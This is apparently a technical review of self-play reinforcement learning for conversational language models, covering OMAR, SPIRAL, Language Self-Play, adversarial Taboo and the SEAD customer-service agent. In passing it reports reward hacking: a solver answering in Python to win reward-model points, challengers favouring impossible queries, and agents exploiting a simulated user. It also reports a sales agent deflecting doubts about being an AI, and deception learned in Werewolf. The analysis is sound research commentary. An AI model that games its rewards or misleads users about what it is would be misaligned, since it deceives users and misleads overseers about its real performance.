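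The conversation ends when someone reaches their goal or leaves, or after five turns each. Each participant then receives one reward for the whole conversation. The algorithm uses these rewards to compute an advantage for every token the model produced in either role, then updates the single set of weights. If Sophia did better than expected and Mia worse, the update makes Sophia's words more likely after a prompt like Sophia's, and Mia's words less likely after a prompt like Mia's.

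### Why participants cannot serve as each other's baseline

Kuba and colleagues' way of computing advantages, which compares several answers to one prompt with their average, is the core of a common method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *Dr. MAS* (2026), which deals with teams of language models, gives the usual formula:

A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is the reward of one sample, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

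OMAR reuses software built for GRPO, but its samples are the participants in one conversation, who have different prompts and goals and determine the outcome together. Jiang and colleagues conclude that comparing them within the group is "ill-defined".

Normalizing rewards across the two participants in a conversation would work badly, because the advantages would depend only on who scored higher. If Sophia scores 8 and Mia 4, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 2, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If Mia scores 7.9 instead, the advantages are still +1 and −1. A conversation that went well for both could produce the same advantages as one that went badly for both. In a cooperative game where both receive the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. And if sellers nearly always outscored buyers, the seller's turns would nearly always get +1, whatever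 the seller said.

The comparison works again if the program plays the same scenario several times and compares Sophia only with Sophia in the other runs. *MARSHAL* (2025), a method for self-play on strategy games, keeps GRPO by computing advantages separately for each player role. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* also groups outputs by role. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) points out that a problem remains, because two runs from the same prompt soon diverge and a later speaker in one run is answering something different from the same speaker in the other. Its method compares outputs across the entire batch instead.

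### Turns first, then tokens

Jiang and colleagues switch to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate the reward still to come from any point in the text. This estimate serves as the baseline, so PPO does not need several attempts at the same scenario. PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Once a token's probability has changed by a set fraction in the favoured direction, typically 20%, the objective gives no benefit for changing it further.

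To turn the critic's estimates into advantages, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the conversation:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Here rₜ is any reward at step t, V is the critic's estimate, and γ reduces credit for steps further from the reward. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the calculation relies on what happened later rather than on the critic's next estimate.

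Standard PPO treats every token as a step, so five turns of 60 tokens put 300 steps between the first word and the reward, and errors in the critic's estimates can build up. Jiang and colleagues found that the resulting advantages varied too much for stable training.

OMAR therefore runs the calculation twice. The first pass treats each turn as one step, so a participant's five turns make only five steps. It uses the critic's estimate at a turn's last token as that turn's value, adds the reward at the final turn, and produces one advantage per turn. The second pass runs over the tokens within each turn and treats that turn's advantage as a reward received at its end, so tokens in the same turn can receive different amounts of credit. If the critic's estimate jumps when Sophia offers $1.80 for a bulk order, the offer can get more credit than the greeting before it.

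*VAGEN* (2025) used this idea before OMAR, with a turn-level and then a token-level calculation, to train models that act on images. *VETTA* (2026) identifies a risk of counting the quality of a turn twice when the two kinds of advantage are added, because token-level advantages also contain a part common to the whole turn. VETTA therefore keeps the turn-level estimate and adds only the difference between each token's advantage and the average for its turn. With a turn advantage of 0.2 and differences of −0.1, 0 and +0.1, three tokens would receive 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

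### How a bad turn earns credit

Splitting the calculation into two passes shortens the path from the reward back to the first turn, but it doesn't reveal which turns were good. OMAR uses a decay of 0.9 per turn. If a conversation of five turns earns a final reward of 1, the reward reaches the earlier turns in these amounts, before the algorithm subtracts any baseline:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
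|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit from a final reward of 1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Suppose Sophia opens politely, insults Mia's shop in her second turn, then apologises and closes a good deal. The insult gets a credit of 0.9³, or about 0.73. This is more than the polite opening gets, because the credit depends only on how close a turn is to the end.

The baseline may not correct this. Say the critic estimated 0.6 before the insult and 0.3 after it. With λ = 1, the calculation leaves out the second estimate and gives the insult 0.73 − 0.6 = +0.13, so this conversation makes insults more likely. With λ = 0, it uses the second estimate and gives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.33, which makes them less likely. But the critic has to learn how much an insult lowers the reward from the same end-of-conversation rewards, and early in training its estimate may not yet drop after one.

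With enough conversations, the problem would shrink even for λ = 1, because insults would come before failed deals more often than before successful ones. Jiang and colleagues make a single pass over about 3,200 scenarios, so the rewards that follow a rare mistake have little chance to average out.

Another approach is to reward individual utterances. *SAVOIR* (2026) describes an earlier method, Sotopia-RL, that scores each utterance on several dimensions. SAVOIR assigns credit using Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the contributions that produced it. Both approaches give more detailed feedback, but they require an estimate of what each utterance contributed.

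### Results in social role-play

SOTOPIA, the role-play environment that supplies OMAR's scenarios, contains 450 tasks with cooperative, competitive or mixed goals. According to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), 70 of these form a harder set with more complex conflicts between the characters' goals.

GPT-5 grades each participant on seven criteria: goal completion, believability and knowledge gained (0 to 10 each), financial benefit and the relationship (−5 to 5 each), and keeping secrets and following social rules (−10 to 0 each). Each participant's reward combines all seven scores.

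Jiang and colleagues argue that rising rewards would be a poor measure of progress, because one participant's gain often comes at the other's expense. They therefore had OMAR's model hold 100 conversations with the original Qwen-2.5-7B, and did the same with a Qwen-2.5-7B trained by Sotopia-RL. GPT-5-Chat judged the results. OMAR's model did moderately better on the criteria used as rewards, apart from secrets and financial benefit, where all models scored close to zero. Its lead was larger on five new criteria: compromise, persuasion, making commitments, empathy and looking for mutual benefit.

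Training did not reward these five criteria directly, so the result is more interesting than a higher training reward. But a closely related model from the same company supplied both the rewards and the final judgements, so any shared conversational preferences would inflate the scores. No people talked to the model or rated it. The comparison also combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and self-play, since the original Qwen had neither.

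Jiang and colleagues find it notable that a model trained to pursue competing goals learned to compromise. The reward offers a fairly direct explanation, because GPT-5 gave partial scores for partly achieved goals and separate points for a good relationship, so a participant who compromised could score well on both. The training is therefore a mixed game, with incentives to both compete and cooperate.

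In one example of the model's "strategic commitment", Alex wants fried chicken and Sam is trying to eat healthily, so Alex proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. This may be good negotiation, but the episode ends before tomorrow, so Alex can get the full benefit of the promise without having to keep it.

### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers. The werewolves know each other, but the villagers do not know anyone else's role. Some villagers have special powers. The Seer, for example, can learn whether another player is a werewolf. After each round of discussion, the players vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they find the werewolves before there are as many werewolves as villagers.

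Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B to play every role on both the werewolf and villager sides. The reward came from the rules of the game. Players on the winning side received 1, or 0.75 if they were eliminated early, and the others received 0. With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The researchers do not give a corresponding figure for the villagers.

They also counted how often players showed certain behaviours:

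| Behaviour | Players who survived | Players eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf hides its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf steers votes towards villagers | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolf supports its teammates | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects players with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villager recognises deception | 51% | 34% |

Both columns describe players in the same games, not the model before and after training. They suggest that these behaviours go along with survival, so a reward for winning might reinforce them. They don't show how much training increased any of these behaviours. Survival could also be partly a cause of the behaviours rather than a result, for instance if werewolves that nobody suspects find it easier to keep hiding.

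### What broke, and what kept training going

Many of the models' turns repeated the game's instructions or other players' words, mixed several languages, or ignored the required format. Jiang and colleagues attribute much of this to the credit problem, which they consider worse in zero-sum games because one team always wins.

Suppose both Werewolf teams start repeating the instructions equally often. One team still wins, so training reinforces its repetitions and penalizes the losing team's. If each side wins half the time and the baseline is 0.5, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out over many games. The reward then doesn't discourage the repetition, and chance can make it more common. A competent outside opponent would beat a team that kept repeating the instructions, but in self-play the opponent is a copy of the model with the same fault.

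The researchers used three remedies:

- **Imitation first.** Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on good conversations, including Werewolf games played by human experts.
- **A filter for each turn.** GPT-5 checked whether a turn sounded natural, contained some reasoning, followed the format and avoided common faults such as mixed languages. If it failed, the program set its turn-level reward to zero.
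- **Early stopping.** They ended training when many turns failed the filter or when the model's choice of words kept becoming more random.

Without these measures, they report, training "fails easily".

In the five-turn example, the filter would cut a garbled second turn's credit from 0.73 to zero. It would help less with a fluently worded mistake. A villager who argues clearly and naturally for eliminating the Seer could pass every check and still receive credit if the villagers win.

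He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether playing both sides causes the trouble. They trained a related 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Werewolf and two other games with hidden roles, using only wins and losses as the reward. Before this training, the model learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models, which alone raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B from 33.3% to 56.7%. Part of OMAR's improvement at Werewolf may therefore also come from imitation.

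The researchers then compared three ways of continuing the training. In self-play, the model controlled both teams. In whole-team training, it controlled one team against Gemma. In single-seat training, it controlled one player, with frozen copies of its earlier version as teammates and Gemma as the opposing team. To compute advantages, they dealt the same starting position eight times and compared results across those games rather than between players within one game.

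After 40 updates, the model trained by self-play won 68.6% of games against Gemma, an opponent not used in training. Near update 90 it collapsed, producing outputs that ran on until they hit the length limit, and restarting did not help. Single-seat training continued without collapse and reached 81.1% after 180 updates. On three games not used in training, the single-seat model won 54.4%, compared with 42.8% for self-play after 40 updates. Whole-team training did almost as well as single-seat training on the training games but stayed near 47% on the new ones.

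Training against a fixed opponent had problems too. In the single-seat run, the share of speeches that were near-verbatim copies of earlier ones rose from 19% to 52% after 120 updates, then fell. Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate rose to 85.6% on the training games but dropped to 44.7% on the new games, so progress on the training games was a poor guide to when to stop.

### Is this "without human supervision"?

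Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract that rich social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision". Like "without human data", this is true only of the reinforcement stage, where no person labelled a turn or showed the model how to compromise.

The three remedies make a broader reading hard to defend because each depended on human input. People played the expert Werewolf games that the model imitated before self-play, wrote the standards for an acceptable turn, and chose the conditions for stopping. GPT-5 applied those standards during training.

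Werewolf comes closer to what the phrase suggests, because the rules alone decide who wins and the reward needs no human judgement. However, human judgement was still needed to keep the players' speech intelligible, and the researchers describe the credit problem as especially severe in this game. Elsewhere in the paper, they write "without direct human supervision", a more careful phrase that fits their experiments better.

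### A separate baseline for each role: SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has one model play both sides of two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker), and a trading game in which the players exchange resources they value differently. A win gives a reward of 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. SPIRAL assigns the same advantage to all of a player's turns in a game, whereas OMAR tries to distinguish good turns from bad ones.

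What SPIRAL adds is a separate baseline for each role in each game. The program keeps a running average of the rewards earned in that role and subtracts it from the new reward:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

Near the end of training, the first player won about 62% of the games between copies and the second player about 38%. If we treat these as a single game, the average reward is about +0.25 for the first player and −0.25 for the second. A win then has an advantage of 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second, whose position is harder. A single baseline for both players would miss this difference, because their rewards always add up to zero and the average is therefore zero. The first player's turns would be pushed up slightly just because that player has the better position. These pushes would cancel out over unlimited games, but in a batch of 128 they add noise.

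Liu and colleagues found that this noise harmed training. Without separate baselines, the reasoning the model wrote before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%. With separate baselines, the model kept writing its reasoning and its scores rose.

#### Do the games teach general reasoning?

SPIRAL's main claim is that skills learned in these games carry over to other tasks. Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics, science and knowledge benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no benchmark-style problems. Imitating 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B raised the average only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits such as working through cases one by one. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's reasoning,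 and it found this habit in 72% of the poker games played late in training and 71% of the mathematics solutions.

The gain depended strongly on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved only from 23.9% to 25.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems took Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0%. Doing SPIRAL first raised this only to 46.5%, but doing it afterwards raised it to 47.9%.

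Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, repeated the SPIRAL procedure with one change. Before self-play, the model imitated Qwen3-32B's moves and reasoning in the same three games. Average scores on 13 benchmarks show where the improvement came from:

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
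| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added 0.2 to 1.9 points, while imitation added far more for three of the four models. The games were not essential either. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 60.8 when it instead imitated Qwen3-32B on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text. Its score fell to 28.8 when it imitated moves in Li and colleagues' games without the reasoning behind them.

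These results don't rule out a larger effect when self-play comes first, as it did in the original experiments. The two studies also differ in how much imitation helped and in their benchmarks and training data. But the results make it less likely that playing against a copy teaches a model something it couldn't learn from a stronger model's written reasoning.

Li and colleagues also had language models write 26 new games and expanded the collection to 336 variants. Separate running averages worked poorly here, because a training run visits most variants only a few times. Scores peaked early, then fell and stayed well below their starting level for most of the run. The researchers replaced the averages with a baseline that combines results from the current batch with a prediction from similar games. With this baseline, self-play after imitation added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

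#### A changing partner or a fixed one?

Liu and colleagues say self-play keeps the opponent at the right level. Throughout training, their model won between 50% and 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Training on Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model left the benchmark average at 33.4%, slightly below the untrained model's, while self-play on the same game raised it to 43.4%. They conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

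He and colleagues found the opposite for games with hidden roles, where training one player against a fixed, stronger opponent gave the best and most stable results. The models' starting points may explain part of the disagreement. SPIRAL's model won none of its games against the fixed Gemini opponent at step 16, so it had few successes to learn from. He and colleagues' model had imitated stronger players and already won more than half its games. The studies also use different measures, mainly academic tests in SPIRAL and game wins in He and colleagues' study.

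Of SPIRAL's three games, the trading game is the most relevant to dialog models because it involves bargaining. Self-play on all three games raised the model's win rate in the trading game against Gemini-2.0-Flash from 15.6% to 33.2%, but an instruction-tuned model in the same comparison won 46.2%.

### Adversarial Taboo: a secret word as the reward

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2024) uses a game played entirely in conversation. An attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it, tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The defender tries to work out the word and has one chance to announce a guess. If the secret word is "conversation", the attacker might ask what two people have when they talk, and a defender who replies "a conversation" loses. A program decides the winner by searching the text for the word and its variants,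 so no judge has to rate the dialogue. If nobody wins within the turn limit, the game is a draw.

SPAG starts with imitation because the open models it used, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, did not follow the rules reliably. GPT-4 played both roles in games with up to 30,000 different target words, and the smaller models learned to imitate the winner's turns. Each model then played against a copy of itself, using target words from a list of 50,000. It completed a round of games before training on them, and repeated this twice.

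The reward gives later turns more weight, on the reasoning that they are closer to the decisive mistake or guess. Each turn counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it. In a game of five turns, the first gets about 12% of the total and the last about 30%. Cheng and colleagues note that this encourages players to finish quickly, and the games did become shorter.

As in Liao and colleagues' negotiation experiment, the models learned only from the winning side. Including negative advantages made training unstable and damaged the models' general language ability. Dropping them avoided this, but then losing never directly made a move less likely. To further protect general ability, the researchers added a KL penalty and mixed in 52,000 ordinary instruction-response examples.

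On eight benchmarks, mostly tests of reasoning, LLaMA-2-7B's average rose from 49.17 to 52.58. Imitating GPT-4's games raised it to 50.22. Further training on the ordinary examples alone took the imitation model to 51.20, which leaves about 1.4 points for three rounds of self-play. For Baichuan-2-13B, the corresponding difference was just under one point. The trained models also got better at Taboo, winning more games against GPT-4 with each round.

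The choice of game also mattered. When Cheng and colleagues tried self-play on two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 47.79 and 48.78, both below its score before any training. They suspect Guess My City covers too narrow a range of topics, whereas Taboo can be about almost anything in the dictionary. They did not check whether the Taboo players had also learned to bluff or cheat, and they warn developers to test for this.

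## When the model also writes the user's side

SPIRAL, OMAR and Taboo start from material that people or other programs supply, such as the rules of a game, a scenario with characters and goals, or a list of target words. For an ordinary chatbot, the starting material is the user's message. In Language Self-Play, the data-free method that Kuba and colleagues at Meta introduced in September 2025, the model writes that message too. One copy of the model (the challenger) writes a query, and another (the solver) answers it.

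### One round of Language Self-Play

Both roles use the same weights. The challenger's prompt asks for a query, and the solver's prompt is that query. A round of training has five steps:

1. The challenger writes N queries.
2. The solver writes several answers to each query, and a reward model gives each answer a score R(q, a).
3. The program averages the scores for each query to get V(q).
4. Each answer receives the advantage R(q, a) − V(q).
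5. Each query receives the advantage V̄ − V(q), where V̄ is the average of V over all N queries.

Training therefore pushes the solver to raise the reward and the challenger to lower it. V(q) serves as a measure of difficulty, because a low average suggests that the model currently answers the query badly. With two queries and four answers to each, V̄ is 0.6 and the advantages are:

| | Rewards | V(q) | Solver's advantages | Challenger's advantage |
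|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2, 0, +0.2, 0 | +0.2 |
| Query 2 | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0, +0.2, 0, −0.2 | −0.2 |

The update makes queries like the first more likely and queries like the second less likely. It also reinforces the best answer to each query, including the easy one.

For each role, the program computes a loss, a number that training makes smaller:

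L = −average(A · ρ) + β · KL(π‖π_ref)

A is the advantage of a piece of text, and ρ is the text's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The KL penalty applies to both roles, so it discourages strange queries as well as strange answers. The program then updates the shared weights using the combined loss, L_solver + α · L_challenger, where α sets how much the challenger's loss counts.

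### Why a meaningless query pays

Suppose the challenger adds a third query, a meaningless string of words, and all four answers to it score 0. V̄ falls to 0.4, and the challenger's advantages become 0 for the first query, −0.4 for the second and +0.4 for the third. The meaningless query now has the highest advantage, but the solver learns nothing from it because four equal scores give four advantages of zero.

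The KL penalty helps prevent gibberish, since the reference model would rarely write it, but does much less to prevent fluent requests for something impossible. The sample queries that Kuba and colleagues print move toward such requests. The query after 500 iterations is about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. The one after 1,000 is for a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank. The one after 1,500 is for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The solver's submarine design gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times.

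Even for sensible queries, V(q) depends on more than difficulty. A reward model learns only how far apart the scores of answers to the same query should be. Adding 0.3 to the score of every answer about cooking wouldn't change the model's predicted preferences. It wouldn't change the solver's advantages either, because V(q) would rise by the same amount. But it would lower the challenger's advantage for cooking queries, so the challenger would learn to avoid the topic even if the solver was bad at it.

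The purely competitive version can end in what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver came to answer most queries in Python, whether or not the query asked for code, because that raised its score. During much of the method's development, the researchers used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, but higher scores from it did not lead to better results on their main benchmark, whichever training method they used. They found the Skywork reward model much more reliable.

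### A quality score for both roles

The full version of Language Self-Play adds a self-reward. A frozen copy of the starting model rates each query and answer together on a seven-point quality scale, and the program adds the rating to both roles' rewards. If R is the reward model's score and Q the quality rating, the solver receives R + Q and the challenger −R + Q. The original game was zero-sum, but these rewards add up to 2Q, so both roles gain from a clear query with a useful answer.

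The next table applies this to three queries, with Q rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and invented ratings:

| Query | V(q) | Average Q | Challenger's advantage without Q | Challenger's advantage with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but clear | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.27 |
| Easy and clear | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.40 | −0.13 |
| Meaningless | 0 | 0.1 | +0.40 | −0.13 |

The meaningless query drops from first place to a tie for last, but this ranking depends on the scales of the two scores. If R varied ten times as much as Q, the meaningless query would still rank first.

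With this change, the method no longer has the minimum-payoff guarantee of zero-sum games. This matters little for a chatbot, which doesn't need much protection against opponents who write gibberish.

### Results on AlpacaEval

Kuba and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions from five sources. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model by ordinary reinforcement learning on prompts from the Alpaca dataset. In a second experiment, they started self-play from this data-trained model. All the win rates below are against the untrained model:

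| Starting model | Without self-play | Zero-sum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Data-trained model | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

A model can win only 40% of the time and still be better than its opponent, because ties count separately. If the judge declared a tie on 30% of the prompts, two equal models would each win 35%. The researchers therefore use the untrained model's win rate against itself as the baseline, and all the trained models exceed that baseline overall.

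Starting from the untrained model, self-play did about as well as training on real prompts, even though it uses no prompts from people. The gap between 40.1% and 40.9% is about six prompts out of 805, too few to rank the methods.

In the second experiment, the full version's win rate rose by 2.2 points, or about 18 prompts. Most of the gain came from a small part of the benchmark, the 80 conversational, open-ended Vicuna prompts. The win rate there rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, or 14 more wins. The zero-sum version reached 36.3% on the same prompts, but its overall win rate fell.

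The full version made the model worse on Koala prompts, which resemble what people type into chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think the cause is the orderly, structured style of the challenger's queries. Their explanation also fits the gain on Vicuna, whose prompts are closer to the challenger's, and it would mean that the solver improved most on prompts like the ones it trained on.

The abstract of the paper's later version, listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, also claims improvement in mathematics and coding. A program can often check answers in those subjects, so the challenger's reward can exclude impossible tasks directly. *SAGE*, which trains models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and Python problems, rewards the challenger only if it solves its own problem and the solver fails, so a meaningless problem earns no reward. Loops of this kind can still collapse in other ways when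 the challenger's answer is wrong.

For open-ended requests, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge. It outperformed two earlier methods on Qwen3 base models of both 4 and 8 billion parameters. R-Zero, which treats the solver's most common answer as correct, raised the average score on open-ended tasks by 3.08 points on the smaller model and 2.31 on the larger, about half its gain on checkable tasks. G-Zero, which has no judge, raised the open-ended average by 1.31 and 2.08 points.

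### SEAD: a simulated customer for the whole call

A challenger that writes only one query never has to react to the answer. *SEAD* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a service agent in conversations of up to 15 turns. The agent phones restaurant owners, played by a language model, and tries to persuade them to join a promotion. The researchers based the task on calls from their employer, the Chinese food delivery company Meituan.

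Full competition would make little sense here, because an owner can refuse any offer. If training rewarded the simulated owner whenever the agent failed, the owner's best strategy would be to hang up every time, however skilled the agent was. Dai and colleagues therefore split the user's side in two.

In SEAD, a profile controller sets up the simulated customer for each call. It picks one of five levels of cooperation, four of emotion and six of trust, which gives 120 possible starting states. It also adds behaviours such as asking whether the caller is an AI, worrying about the cost, or losing attention. A separate role-play model then plays the customer, adjusting the three levels as the call goes on. All the components use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the agent and the customer start as the same model, but only the agent is trained. This makes SEAD a looser form of self-play than Language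 Self-Play.

#### Difficulty without a hostile user

The controller keeps a record of how often the agent succeeds from each starting state. If CR is this completion rate, the controller chooses the state with a probability proportional to

1 − |CR − 0.5|.

A state where the agent succeeds half the time has a weight of 1. A state where it always or never succeeds has a weight of 0.5, so it still comes up half as often.

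Even odds are favoured because of their effect on the advantages. The agent receives 1 if the owner agrees and 0 otherwise. If ten similar calls all fail, every advantage is zero. If five succeed, the successful calls get +0.5 and the others −0.5, so all ten affect the update. The controller has no incentive to find hopeless cases, unlike the zero-sum challenger in Language Self-Play, which gets the highest reward when the solver is certain to fail. It also can't write nonsense, since it only chooses from prepared descriptions.

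Dai and colleagues say that SEAD needs no dialogue data, but they extracted the owners' behaviour patterns from more than 100,000 real company conversations. The agent also receives the company's standard operating procedures.

#### What the agent learned

The trained agent persuaded the simulated owner in 52.0% of calls, compared with 38.7% for the untrained model and 44.2% for GPT-4o. Successful calls took 9.6 turns on average, down from 10.5 before training. The agent's accuracy in estimating the owner's cooperation, emotion and trust also rose slightly, from 0.883 to 0.912.

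Dai and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Training setup | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| User model trained against the agent | 35.2% |
| Fixed user model, no profile controller | 47.7% |
| Fixed user model, profiles chosen without regard to past results | 50.2% |
| Full method | 52.0% |

Keeping the simulated user fixed made the largest difference. When the researchers trained the user as an opponent, it began to accept offers or hang up regardless of what the agent said, and its human-likeness rating fell from 4.7 to 3.3 out of 5. If the same user also took the test calls, part of the low completion rate would be due to its arbitrary refusals rather than a worse agent. Choosing difficulty based on past results added only 1.8 points. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed partner.

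The comparison with GPT-4o favours the trained agent because it had practised on this kind of simulated owner, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. The role-play model's final state also determines whether a call counts as a success, so an agent could raise its score by finding arguments that work on Qwen but not on restaurant owners. Dai and colleagues report no trial with real customers, and they say future work should measure customer satisfaction better.

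The task reward depends only on whether the owner agrees, not on whether the agent's statements are true. In one published example, the owner is sceptical about talking to an AI, and the agent uses what the researchers call an "identity defense" strategy to stop them hanging up.

### How model-played users differ from people

Dai and colleagues support the realism of their simulated owners with a GPT-5.1 rating of 4.67 out of 5 for human-like behaviour. Studies that compare simulated users directly with people are less reassuring. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail service requests. They then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so differences in the results came from the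 users.

The researchers measured style mostly by matching words and patterns. The figures for GPT-4o show how far a capable chat model can be from the people it imitates:

| Share of user turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address, order number and date in the first message, where a person might open by asking for help with "a return under Sarah". When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulated customers more often suggest another approach.

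These habits make the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. An agent that trains with such users gets little practice at asking for missing details or calming an angry customer, because it can earn the reward without doing either.

Simulated users also differ from people when they rate the conversation afterwards. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall score by 18%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. This calls for caution about SEAD's realism ratings, which came from the same model, although in SEAD it rated simulated owners and had human-labelled examples to guide it.

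More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. Zhou and colleagues scored models on an index from 0 to 100 that combined four measures of behaviour with measures of task outcomes and ratings. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small test on 50 tasks, a prompt based on the differences the study found made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

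UserLM-8B, which was fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat to imitate users, scored only 62.0 on the index. In the trial with 283 people by Suh and colleagues, however, a simulator fine-tuned on the same collection was the only one that produced an assistant people preferred. The tasks may explain much of the difference. In τ-bench, the simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions about bookings and orders, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of models fine-tuned to imitate users to weak instruction-following. In open conversation, the user has a looser goal, and it matters more that the messages sound like those people write. A simulator that works well for training one kind of assistant can therefore work poorly for another.

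The gap extends beyond customer service to coding and writing tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 model-based user simulators with real users on these tasks and finds a large difference in the range of behaviour. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour brought the range closer to that of real users.

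*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants. Both views can be right, because if simulated users inflated every assistant's success rate by ten points, the ranking would still be correct. Training demands more of a simulator than ranking does, because the assistant's behaviour keeps shifting towards whatever that simulator rewards.

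### Training with imperfect users

The challenger in Language Self-Play writes only opening messages, and a comparison by Suh and colleagues suggests that it matters whether these come from real people. When a role-playing model wrote all the user's messages during training, the trained assistant beat its untrained version in 55.4% of comparisons on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. When real people's messages opened the training conversations and the role-playing model wrote only the rest, the win rate rose to 59.9%. With the simulator fitted to real users, it reached 68.4%, so realistic replies later in the conversation appear to matter too.

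An assistant trained with cooperative users also does worst in the later turns. Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with a role-playing model and real opening messages with one trained with the fitted simulator. When a role-playing model played the user, the gap between the two assistants stayed roughly constant as conversations got longer. When the fitted simulator played the user, both did worse in later turns, but the one trained with the role-playing model declined much faster, which a single-turn benchmark would not show.

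*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) finds that making simulated users less helpful is not enough to prepare agents for difficult users. The study trains some agents with users who supply everything needed and others with users who leave things out, then tests each agent with both kinds. For a 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the agents trained with less forthcoming users lost fewer points when the test user became less forthcoming, but only because they scored lower with the helpful user. They did no better with the difficult user. The study's own method trains the agent to keep track of what a task requires, what is still missing and how to obtain it.

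A simulated user can also provide the reward. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators that assess each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, these assessments worked better as rewards than scores from an external judge and needed much less computing. They also give feedback after every turn, whereas SEAD's agent gets it only after the owner's final decision. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary simulators give generous ratings, which is a reason to check these assessments against people's own.

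An assistant can still learn something useful from an imperfect simulator. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to ask questions when a request lacks important information, using simulated users with a simple model of impatience. The benefits carried over to people. However, participants answered fewer questions when they used the trained assistant, which the model of impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that users stop answering once they feel they have said enough, but continue if something important is still missing. A simulator could reproduce this because the program knows which details the simulated user has not yet mentioned, so one trial with people could improve many later simulated conversations.

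## Where the reward comes from, and how judges are gamed

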